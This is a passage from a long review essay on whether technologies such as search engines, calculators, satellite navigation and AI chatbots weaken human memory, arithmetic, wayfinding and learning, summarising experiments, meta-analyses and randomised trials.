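These scans measure brain activity, but the claim is about skill. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* reports a direct test of recognition in 97 literate, barely literate and illiterate people from the same social background. Those who had learned to read were better at recognising objects, even after the researchers adjusted for general ability and familiarity with taking tests. People who learn to read may differ in other ways that the adjustments missed, so this doesn't prove that reading improves recognition, but it is hard to reconcile with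 a serious loss of that skill.

Only a randomised trial can rule out such differences. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024), Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of teaching over two weeks, either in letters and their sounds or in spoken language. They recorded the children's brain responses to words, faces and cars before and after. If the response to words grew at the expense of faces, the children whose response to words grew most should have had the largest drop in their response to faces. In the group that studied letters, the two responses tended to rise together (correlation +0.48). But two weeks was too short for a clear word area to develop, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens over years of school.

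Some brain tissue does seem to change use over years. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* describes two studies that scanned the same children repeatedly. In both, the word area grew mostly out of tissue that had only a weak preference, for tools in one study and limbs in the other, and not out of tissue for faces. Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues (2026), in *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood*, compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults and confirmed that children have more brain tissue that responds chiefly to hands and arms. They note that young children look at hands a lot, whereas literate adults tend to look at text, so the change may follow from what people practise looking at. Nobody seems to have shown that adults are worse than children at recognising hands.

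The best evidence that learning to read weakens a skill concerns mirror images. The visual system treats them as equivalent, since a cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* explains that children learning to read have to overcome this, because b and d are different letters. For *A cultural side effect* (2014), Régine Kolinsky and Tânia Fernandes asked people whether two pictures showed the same object, whichever way it faced. Mirror images hindered readers, but illiterate people were almost unaffected when the objects were familiar. So learning to read does seem to weaken a skill slightly, though not through lack of practice. The loss is tiny, however, and it affects vision, whereas Thamus was worried about memory.

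### What people remember when a computer saves it

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner made the "Google effect" famous with four experiments in *Science* in 2011. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would delete the statements recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them, whether or not the experimenters had asked them to remember. In another, the computer filed each statement in a folder, and people remembered the folder better than the statement.

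Sparrow and colleagues explained this with Wegner's idea of transactive memory, in which people divide up the work of remembering. In a couple, for example, one partner may remember birthdays and the other where the insurance papers are, and each needs to know only whom to ask. Sparrow's team suggested that people now treat computers in the same way. Although the finding is known as the Google effect, people in the typing experiment did not use Google. They were responding to the expectation that the computer would save what they typed, as they might if they had written it in a notebook.

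Experiments with notes give similar results. Michelle Eskritt and Sierra Ma (2014) had people study cards for a game that requires remembering where matching pairs lie. Some took notes, which the experimenters then unexpectedly took away. The note-takers remembered the positions less well than people who had only studied the cards, because they had not learned what they expected to be able to read.

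Another experiment in the 2011 paper seemed to show that hard trivia questions make people think of computers, because people were then slower to name the colour in which words like "Google" appeared. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated it as part of a project that retested 21 social science findings from *Nature* and *Science*, and did not find the effect. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) reported another unsuccessful attempt. The result about saving has held up better, though Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved statements less well only if they believe the saving is reliable.

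The meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pools 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 people in all. The comparisons measure very different things, including mental effort, confidence in one's own intelligence and searching habits. One article is about reading exam texts on screen and another about physics lessons with tablets, so the overall average is not an estimate of how much memory people have lost to Google. The largest clear effect was on confidence (0.91 standard deviations). For direct measures of cognition the estimate was 0.56, but the plausible range ran from −0.15 to 1.28, so the effect could be zero.

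Not remembering one thing can also help people remember another. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015) had people study a list of words in one computer file and then a second list in another. People who saved the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second list. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable, and also when the first file held only two words, presumably because so short a list takes up little room in memory. Runge and colleagues (2019) found that saving a list also improved people's performance on arithmetic afterwards. On these tasks, it often makes sense to give up remembering the saved material in exchange for doing better at what comes next.

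People who rely on an external record can usually still remember what is in it if they want to. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports three experiments, each with 172 people, in which participants copied a pattern of coloured shapes that they could look back at freely. When looking back took longer, people did it less, worked more slowly and remembered the patterns better in a surprise test. In the third experiment, the researchers made some people look back as much as possible but warned them of the test. These people remembered the patterns almost as well as those who had looked back less.

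Thamus's other prediction, the appearance of wisdom, has fairly good support. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) had some people search the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works. Afterwards, the searchers rated their ability to answer unrelated questions without the internet more highly than people who had not searched did. *The Cognitive Architecture of Digital Externalization* (2023), a review of research on storing information in devices, similarly concludes that learners often remember only the gist of information, or where to find it, but believe they have memorised all of it. This false confidence matters because people have no reason to learn what they think they already know.

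### "Technology may change cognition without necessarily harming it"

In a 2021 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Lorenzo Cecutti, Anthony Chemero and Spike Lee argued that there was no clear evidence that digital technology does lasting harm to people's mental abilities. They accepted that the short-term effects were real, but said researchers and journalists had mistaken them for permanent ones.

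In *Your smartphone is not making you dumber*, a summary for general readers, Cecutti and Lee base their case partly on the saving experiment, in which people remembered information well when they thought the computer would not keep it. They say technology reduces the need to remember, but the ability survives. They also think phones distract people largely because people care about what is on them, such as messages from friends, and laboratory tasks are dull by comparison. They expect the phone would do less damage if the task mattered more. Like Cole and Griffin, they think a tool changes the task. A person who relies on a search engine stores less in memory, but she has to turn a question into a search phrase and interpret the results.

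Cecutti took the argument further in an interview for Nautilus' *Reports of a Baleful Internet Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2021). Nearly everyone in the 2011 experiment had probably used search engines for years, he said, so if these had damaged memory, both groups should have struggled. But the experiment compared the groups only with each other, so it cannot show whether both had got worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in 1990 would have remembered 10 of 20 statements when they expected to lose them and 7 when they expected to keep them, and that people today remember 8 and 5. The difference is 3 both times, although everyone's memory has got worse. To detect the decline, researchers would have needed people who had never used a search engine, and few American students fit that description by 2011.

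Other evidence fills part of the gap, most directly a randomised trial by Karin Slegers and colleagues (2009), which Gong and Yang mention. Older people who had never used the internet received training and then used an internet-connected computer at home for a year, while others did not. The trial found no effect on their mental abilities, good or bad. But they were beginners in their sixties and seventies, and they probably went on remembering most things as they always had.

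Two larger bodies of data also suggest no general decline. Gilles Gignac (2015) gathered 85 years of results on digit span, a test of how many numbers people can repeat straight after hearing them, and found no change. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) pooled studies of more than 400,000 middle-aged and older adults, and found that those who used digital technology had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment. People whose minds are failing tend to give up computers, which could explain much of the difference, although the link remained when studies adjusted for health and education. Neither result directly tests Thamus's claim. Digit span measures a basic ability rather than a particular skill like learning a speech by heart, and Cash and Kelly's team expect losses mainly in particular skills.

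There is some evidence that people practise remembering less once they get used to searching. Storm, Stone and Aaron Benjamin (2017) asked people hard trivia questions, which some had to answer from memory and others with Google. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose either method. Those who had used Google were more likely to choose it, and 30 per cent of them did not try to answer a single easy question from memory. Searching therefore displaced practice, at least in the short term. To show that it also weakens memory, an experimenter would have to keep people searching for months and then test how well they learn something new without a computer.

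Most newer studies, including the brain recordings of people who write essays with AI, don't do this either. They mainly test what people remember or learn from one piece of work, so they show when people fail to form particular memories. Cecutti told Nautilus that he was more worried about children, whose self-control is still developing and who may not yet know when to rely on a device. An adult who uses a search engine learned to remember things at school and can still do so without a computer. A child who has always been able to look things up may never learn to, and none of these experiments tests for that.

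## Have calculators and satellite navigation weakened arithmetic and wayfinding?

Calculators have done little harm to the arithmetic of children who used them alongside ordinary lessons, but they can hold back children who haven't yet learned their multiplication tables. University students in Canada have become much slower at arithmetic since the early 1990s, and calculators are probably only part of the reason. People who follow satellite navigation learn less about the places they pass through. It is less clear whether years of use weaken their general ability to find their way, because the heaviest users may have been poor navigators to begin with.

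Krakauer counted both calculators and satellite navigation among his competitive tools. Researchers could test the effect of calculators on arithmetic more directly than anyone has tested the effects of search engines. Schools gave calculators to some classes and not to others, sometimes for months, and then set everyone the same test without calculators.

### Tests without the calculator

*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980) reviews 34 early studies. A typical study compared classes that used calculators in mathematics lessons with classes that did not. The calculator classes did better at computation, especially when they could also use calculators in the test, but there was little sign that they understood the mathematics better. Gains on tests that allowed calculators do not show that students' own arithmetic improved.

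In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 research reports on calculator use in schools and looked separately at tests taken without calculators. In every grade except Grade 4, average pupils who had used calculators alongside traditional teaching did slightly better with pencil and paper than pupils who had not. The gain was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil up at most eight places in a group of 100. In Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hinder basic skills. This is plausible because many children that age are still mastering multiplication and long division, but one bad result among so many grades could also be chance.

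In *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, Ellington (2000) applied Hembree's method to 53 studies, and published an updated analysis of 54 in 2003. Pupils who had calculators in both lessons and tests did better at calculation and problem solving. Results on tests without calculators were mixed, but calculator use did not hold pupils back. Calculator users were again better at carrying out calculations, by under a fifth of a standard deviation. Dessart supervised both dissertations, so this is not an entirely independent check on the 1986 result, but most of the studies were new.

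In a stricter review in 2008, the National Mathematics Advisory Panel, which advised the American government, accepted only 11 studies, only one of them less than 20 years old. It concluded that calculators had little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods of up to a year. It also warned that fluency would suffer if calculators kept pupils from learning to recall answers automatically.

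Newer reviews mostly cover technology in general. Young, Gorumek and Hamilton (2018) combined 18 meta-analyses of technology in mathematics teaching and found small to large benefits. According to NCM's *A thirty-year look at studies on computer-assisted math*, Young had also found that achievement rose most with tools that did the computing for pupils. But this work concerns achievement in general, so it adds little to what Hembree, Dessart and Ellington found about pupils working unaided.

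### Calculators in place of practice

Most pupils in these studies kept doing sums by hand, so calculators replaced little of their practice. The results are reassuring for teachers who add calculators to their lessons, but they are much weaker evidence about a child who uses one for every sum.

Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz (2008) had third-graders study multiplication problems either by working out the answers or by reading them off a calculator, then tested them without calculators. Children who knew few of their multiplication tables did better if they had worked out the answers. For children who already knew a fair number, the method made no difference. So the calculator interfered with learning the skill more than with keeping it, at least over a single short session.

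Calculators can also leave more time for practice. From 1986, the Calculator-Aware Number curriculum project in England and Wales let primary pupils use calculators whenever they liked. Teachers stopped teaching the standard written column methods and put more emphasis on mental arithmetic. Kenneth Ruthven (1998) compared older primary pupils from project schools with pupils from similar schools outside the project. The project pupils were more likely to work sums out in their heads, and they used more powerful mental methods. Schools had not joined at random, and enthusiastic teachers may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a calculator always amputates arithmetic.

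### Why did students get slower at sums?

The evidence from whole populations looks worse. *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* (LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie, 2017) reports on Canadian students aged 18 to 24 who solved problems such as 34 + 17, 52 − 19 and 127 × 9. On a combined measure of speed and accuracy, students in 2010 scored about half as well as those in the early 1990s. Elsewhere, the article gives the decline as 25 to 40 per cent over 20 years. Even 25 per cent is a large decline for a skill that schools still teach.

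The students still understood what division means, but they recalled the answer to 48 ÷ 6 only about 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise they subtracted sixes repeatedly, worked up from a fact they knew, such as 6 × 6 = 36, or guessed. Nobody had tested the same people when they were younger, so they may never have been fluent, rather than having lost the skill.

LeFevre and colleagues mainly blame schools for the declines. In the late 1990s, many Canadian provinces broadened their mathematics curricula. Ontario came to expect 50 to 75 skills in each grade, and teachers encouraged pupils to use several strategies instead of drilling them in the fastest one, as they had before. LeFevre's team also found that the declines were linked to the age when students said they started using a calculator.

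The curriculum explanation doesn't fit the timing well. Carleton University's *Math Fluency Practice* reports that students educated in the 1990s already scored 20 per cent lower than those educated in the 1980s. A 20-year-old who took the test in 2005 would have left primary school in about 1997, too early for most of the new curricula to have affected how she learned her tables. Calculators fit the dates better. But if later students started using calculators earlier and scored lower for some other reason, calculator use and low scores would be correlated even if calculators did no harm. Universities were also admitting a larger share of young people, which would lower the average student's score even if nobody's arithmetic got worse.

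Results are similarly mixed in other countries. In Northern Ireland, university students' average score on a mathematical reasoning test fell from 53 per cent in 1992 to 41 per cent in 2002, and psychology students scored 46 per cent in 2013. Their calculation, however, got markedly worse over three decades. As Dutch schools changed what they asked children to practise, pupils at the end of primary school got worse at complicated multiplication and division between 1987 and 2004 but better at estimation, according to national assessments. Marian Hickendorff and colleagues (2009) traced part of the decline in division to pupils who no longer wrote down their working.

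According to the most recent figures, from Tramonte and Emery (2026), the median Canadian 15-year-old lost the equivalent of several years of learning between 2009 and 2025, ranging from 2.1 years in Quebec to 4.8 in New Brunswick. Calculators were already everywhere in 2009, and the international tests behind such comparisons let pupils use them, so the figures don't show how well pupils do arithmetic without one.

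### What people learn from a route they follow

Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had three groups walk six routes, one with a GPS device, one with paper maps, and one unaided after an experimenter had guided them along each route once. At the end, people pointed back towards the start and drew the route. The GPS group did both less accurately than the group that had followed the experimenter. The GPS group also walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups, so in this case the device didn't improve performance even while people were using it. Screens in 2008 were small and few people were used to them.

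Stefan Münzer and colleagues (2012) found a clearer trade-off. People who followed a navigator's route instructions made fewer wrong turns than people who used a map or a compass, but they learned less about where places were in relation to one another. Gary Burnett and Kate Lee (2005) had found something similar with experienced drivers in a simulated neighbourhood. *Smartphones and Cognition* reports that half the drivers studied a map for as long as they liked before setting off. The others saw it for 20 seconds and then followed voice instructions, and they learned less about the neighbourhood.

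Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) published the first meta-analysis of this research, *GPS use and navigation ability*. They found 23 studies and could pool 18. People who used GPS more knew less about their surroundings (correlation −0.18) and rated their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and −0.18 corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The correlation with wayfinding, meaning how well people reached their destinations, was 0.07, too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

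The studies behind these averages disagree. Of the six experiments on knowledge of surroundings, two found that GPS users did worse, two found no difference and two found that they did better. In one of the two favourable experiments, people could use the device during the test, and in the other they did better on only one measure. Miola and colleagues judged that about 69 per cent of all the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. They also noted that researchers had mostly tested wayfinding while people were using GPS, so the wayfinding average mainly measures assisted performance. Hardly any studies have tested how well regular users find their way without the device.

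Knowing less about a route is also a smaller loss than having a worse sense of direction. As with the saved trivia in the memory experiments, people had not learned something they didn't expect to need, and they could probably learn it by repeating the trip without the device. Not knowing the route can still matter during the trip, though. The Third Hemisphere's *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification* retells a case from Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs's study of Inuit hunters in Igloolik, Arctic Canada. During a search in a blizzard, a GPS device was leading the party towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice. An elder noticed and guided them by the wind and snowdrifts instead.

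### Do navigators create poor navigators?

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) is the most often cited study on the loss of a general ability. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal and estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers then explored two virtual mazes, each with paths leading out from a central platform and landmarks such as mountains around the edge, and had to learn which paths led to hidden objects. A person can learn this by remembering where the paths lie relative to the landmarks, or by memorizing a set of responses, such as "go left when I see the pyramids". Only the first method still works well when the paths appear in new combinations.

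Drivers with more hours of GPS use did slightly worse. They relied less on the landmarks, noticed fewer of them and drew poorer maps. The correlations were between about −0.20 and −0.26, which account for about 4 to 7 per cent of the differences between people. The researchers compared three measures of GPS use with 11 measures of navigation, and only nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant, even with a one-sided test for harm.

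Three years later Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS most in between had declined most on some measures, with a correlation of −0.68 on one maze test. Because the sample was so small, the plausible range was wide, from −0.91 to −0.10. The follow-up was unplanned, and many of the original drivers had moved away or could not be reached. All 13 had used GPS during the three years, so there was no comparison group that had gone without it.

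People who get lost easily may use GPS more, so a link between GPS use and poor wayfinding doesn't by itself show that GPS weakens the skill. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that the effect could run in both directions. Somebody who lacks confidence could use GPS, get less practice and become less confident still.

Dahmani and Bohbot argued against the idea that a poor sense of direction leads people to use GPS more, because the heaviest users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But in the same study, drivers who rated themselves highly made more errors on one maze test, and on the other, self-ratings were unrelated to performance. Poor navigators might therefore have used GPS more without thinking of themselves as poor navigators. Dahmani and Bohbot cautioned against strong conclusions, but retellings tend to omit this. The Third Hemisphere,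 for example, reported that they had found that GPS use "caused subsequent declines in spatial memory".

Ishikawa's 2019 study was a little better because it also measured spatial aptitudes such as mental rotation. People who had used in-car navigators more over the years found their way less efficiently, even after accounting for those aptitudes. But the navigation test had only three trials, so its scores were not very reliable.

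The best way around the problem is to randomly assign people to use satellite navigation or go without, and then test everyone unaided. Some of the route experiments did this, but only over a single visit, which is too short to change anyone's sense of direction. Studies should also test people beforehand, so that each person's later results can be compared with their earlier ones.

Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) tested whether prolonged GPS use affects wayfinding. For three months, 17 volunteers navigated with GPS smart glasses while 16 others explored new places on foot without GPS. Both groups tried to find their way around a virtual city before and after. Using the glasses made no difference to how well people did without a map. In the GPS group, the researchers saw weaker links between the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, and some other regions, but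 they called this result exploratory. They did not assign people to groups at random; volunteers who already wore spectacles, for instance, went into the comparison group. The GPS group also used the navigator for only about 33 hours on average, much less than a regular driver might in a year.

If GPS damaged people's navigation, or if bad navigators used it more, the heaviest users should do worse on average. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, found no such link when they asked people to study a map and then find their way through an unfamiliar place. This counts against both possibilities, at least for that task. Topete's team, however, found that people who said they depended on GPS were worse at learning the layout of a virtual campus. The two teams asked about GPS use differently, and reported dependence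 may partly reflect how lost a person feels without the device.

Hours of GPS use are also a crude measure of how much wayfinding practice people lose. Topete and colleagues found that people most often used GPS to check traffic and arrival times, and relied on it less in places they knew. A commuter who checks the traffic and then drives a familiar route loses no practice. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, found that people who used GPS to work out where they were did better on a map task, although they also depended on it more. This doesn't show that such use improves map skills, since people who like maps may be more likely to use GPS that way.

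Young people who have always had satellite navigation may be the most at risk of poor wayfinding. *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* (He, Protzko and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,065 adults of all ages, with results consistent with younger people failing to develop the skill. But the survey relied on self-reports, and young adults have also had fewer years of practice at finding their way around.

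### London's taxi drivers

Licensed London taxi drivers, by contrast, have built up unusual wayfinding skill through practice. To qualify, a trainee has to learn about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross and thousands of places of interest. Learning "the Knowledge", as trainees call it, usually takes three to four years.

Eleanor Maguire and colleagues (2000) compared brain scans of 16 London taxi drivers with those of 50 men who did not drive taxis. The taxi drivers had more tissue at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front, and both differences were larger in men who had driven for longer. In 2006 Maguire and colleagues compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who drive in the same traffic but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers again had more tissue at the back and less at the front. They knew London better but were worse at recalling a complicated line drawing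 after a delay. However, men with this sort of brain may have been more likely to become taxi drivers.

Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, answered that objection by following 79 trainee taxi drivers. At the start, brain scans and memory tests showed no detectable difference between those who would qualify, those who would fail, and 31 men who were not training. Three to four years later, the 39 who qualified had gained tissue at the back of the hippocampus. The 20 who failed and returned for testing had not, nor had the men who were not training. The successful trainees had studied for about 35 hours a week, twice as long as the others. At that rate, they would have studied for nearly 6,000 hours in total.

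The newly qualified drivers recalled less of a complicated drawing after half an hour than the men who had not trained, although the two groups had done equally well before the training. Earlier studies had found similar weaknesses in experienced drivers. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* found that they were worse at learning pairs of words, and *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* found that they took longer to learn where 16 objects lay on a table. Their skill did carry over to an unfamiliar town, whose layout they learned better than other people did.

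This looks more like McLuhan's fixed total than anything in the research on calculators, since gains in one kind of memory seem to have weakened another. But no tool was involved, and the loss came from practising a skill, not from giving one up. The new drivers did worse than the comparison group on only one test in the 2011 study, the drawing. The loss may also be temporary, because retired drivers showed the reverse pattern in both brain and memory. Nobody seems to have tested whether drivers who leave the work to satellite navigation avoid this loss.

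### Which losses last?

Standard deviations allow a rough comparison of the two tools, though the figure for students' fluency exists only as a percentage.

| Skill | Size of the loss | How lasting | How quickly regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written arithmetic, after lessons with calculators | None on average, small in Grade 4 | Few studies lasted longer than a year | Little to regain |
| Fluency of Canadian students, early 1990s to 2010 | 25 to 50 per cent, from several causes | At least into early adulthood | Unknown |
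| Knowledge of a place, after using a navigator there | Nearly 0.4 standard deviations | Probably until the person explores it unaided | Probably within a few trips |
| General wayfinding, heavy users of navigators | None after three months, and about 0.4 standard deviations if navigators explain the whole gap in Montreal | Unknown | Unknown |

The largest loss is in students' arithmetic fluency, where it is also hardest to tell how much calculators are to blame. The best-established loss from satellite navigation is that people learn less about the particular places they travel through. It is also the least serious, because it is limited to those places.

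Arithmetic should come back quickly to anyone who was once good at it, as lapsed skills usually do. An accountant who has become rusty at her multiplication tables probably needs a few days of practice. A student who still works out 48 ÷ 6 by subtraction may need closer to the months of practice children get at school.

Wayfinding may be harder to restore by practice alone. Ishikawa and Montello (2006) drove 24 people along the same unfamiliar routes once a week for ten weeks. Most either had a good idea of the layout from the first session or never got one. Such large differences between people with the same practice are a further reason to suspect reverse causation. To find out what regular users have lost and how fast they can get it back, researchers would have to persuade a random half of them to stop using satellite navigation for several months and test everyone throughout.

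## Do people learn less when AI helps them?

People usually learn less if the AI gives them the answers. In randomised trials on school mathematics, fractions, reading and programming, people who practised with a chatbot did worse on a later test without it than people who had practised alone. The gaps ranged from about a fifth to three-quarters of a standard deviation. In one trial, people who practised with a chatbot that gave only hints did no worse on the later test. Most of the trials gave people less than an hour with AI and tested them minutes later, so they are good evidence that people learned less but much weaker evidence that anyone lost an ability.

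Nearly every driver had a GPS navigator before researchers thought to assign some people to go without one. Chatbots are just as common, but several research teams have still been able to give one to half of a school's classes for an afternoon and withhold it from the rest.

### A test without the chatbot

As with navigators, researchers need to decide at random who gets the AI, because students who choose to use a chatbot may be weaker or keener than those who don't. Both groups then practise the same material and take the same test without AI. A test before the practice also helps, because it shows whether students in the group that does worse at the end learned less or lost skills they already had.

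Few studies of AI in education can test cause and effect. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) reported that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers had found only 52 that could.

Surveys are easier to run but, like the studies of habitual GPS users, they can't show cause and effect. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that prompts people to reflect on their use of AI, summarises a study by Michael Gerlich of 666 people. Those who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking, especially if they were young. But people who find critical thinking hard may be quicker to ask a chatbot.

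### A thousand pupils in Turkey

The best-known trial is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey took part in the autumn of 2023. The school puts pupils into its classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class one of three ways of practising mathematics.

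Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the pupils practised problems on it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Marks for both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades, so pupils had a reason to get the practice problems right by any means available.

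Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to help with the problem. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window but had longer instructions. These included the correct solution, a list of mistakes that teachers expected, and a direction to give hints but never the full answer.

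In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils with GPT Base scored about 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils with books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored about 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored about 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. These percentages come from the paper's averages and estimated differences.

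| How pupils practised | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score without AI, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

A fall of 17 per cent from 32 marks is only about five marks, or a fifth of a standard deviation. That is similar in size to the gain Hembree and Dessart found for pupils who used calculators. But these pupils fell that far behind after one practice period on each topic.

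GPT Base often gave wrong answers, which could have taught pupils wrong methods. The researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right 51 per cent of the time. But pupils did no worse on the exam problems where GPT Base had made logical errors on the practice version. They probably weren't following its reasoning closely enough to be misled by it. Most of their messages to GPT Base asked for the answer. Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly tried the problems themselves.

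Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. If pupils learned less because of those mistakes, better models would have fixed the problem by now. But if they learned less because they copied the answers, a more accurate chatbot would raise their practice marks and leave them just as badly prepared for the exam.

Pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done much better in the exam. Even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work. A pupil who gets twice as many practice problems right has an obvious reason to think she is learning.

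The trial is evidence against McLuhan's view that how people use a medium hardly matters. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model and interface, but only GPT Base lowered exam scores. GPT Tutor didn't raise them, though its users had more than doubled their practice scores. In Salomon's terms, the tutor had a very large effect while students were using it (an effect "with" the technology) and almost no effect afterward (an effect "of" the technology).

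In Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says he had not expected AI to harm learning. He adds that they tested a single tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering", at one school and only over the short term. A better tutor might have improved learning instead of leaving it about the same.

### Ten minutes of fractions

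Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, people solved 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and get the right one. This group then lost access to the AI without warning and did the last three problems alone. The other group worked alone throughout.

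Liu and colleagues counted how many of the last three problems people solved and how many they skipped. People faced no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated a skipped problem as a sign that someone had given up.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions trial | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
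| Second fractions trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading trial | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first fractions trial is probably too big, because the researchers excluded more of the weak participants from the group that worked alone than from the AI group. They dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure that everyone left could do basic fractions. This removed 41 of the 163 people who had worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI, since somebody who cannot add fractions can still copy an answer from the AI.

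In the extreme case where none of the dropped participants would have solved any of the last three problems, including them would bring both groups' averages to about 55 per cent and the gap would disappear. Some of them would surely have solved a problem or two, so this overstates the error, but the 16-point gap is still not a reliable estimate.

Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem and designed the second fractions trial to avoid it. Everyone began with three easy problems and no help, and the researchers excluded anyone who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 11.7 per cent with AI and 12.9 per cent without. People who worked without AI had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, which was removed at the same point as the AI. The gap in solving shrank to 6 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and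 the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

In the reading trial, people answered practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, five with AI and then three without. The gap was 13 points. This trial also dropped people based on a test they took before the AI appeared, though that test had only one question.

About half of each gap could come from skipping, because the researchers counted a skipped problem as unsolved. In the first fractions trial, the share of problems skipped was 9 percentage points higher in the AI group, and the share solved was 16 points lower. So some of the people who did worse may have been able to solve the problems but unwilling to try. The AI had just given them a dozen answers, and they would get the same pay whether or not they tried. Liu's team suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task ought to take,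 so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. This is plausible, but the trials did not test it. Unwillingness is unlikely to explain everything, since the Turkish pupils did worse in exams that counted towards their grades.

Probably nobody forgot how to add fractions in ten minutes. The people who worked alone had solved eleven or twelve problems in a row just before the test, and the AI group had not had that practice. Liu's team didn't test anyone later in the day, so they don't know whether the difference lasted even an hour.

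In the second fractions trial, the researchers also asked people how they had used the AI. The 61 per cent who mostly asked for answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent solved by people who had never had AI. The 12 per cent who had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent. They had practised in the same way as the people without AI, so most of the gap between these two groups must come from differences in the people themselves. The same may be true of those who asked for hints, so their higher score may not mean that asking for hints protects learning.

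### Fifty-two programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new for work. They paid 52 programmers to write two short programs using Trio, a Python add-on for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. All of them had instructions and could search the web. Half also had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write both programs correctly if asked.

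After at most 35 minutes they took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code did and what was wrong with them. The researchers left out code-writing questions because small spelling or punctuation errors would have distorted the scores.

The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, it is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the largest gap in any of these trials. It appeared at every level of experience.

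The programmers with AI gained little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. But all 26 of them completed the second program, while four of the others ran out of time. Some of the programmers with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. They typically hit three errors and had to fix them on their own, while those with AI hit one. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, which is consistent with this explanation. That gap is worrying for companies that want people to check AI-written code, because those people need to be good at finding errors.

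The researchers watched recordings of everyone's screen and sorted 24 of the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

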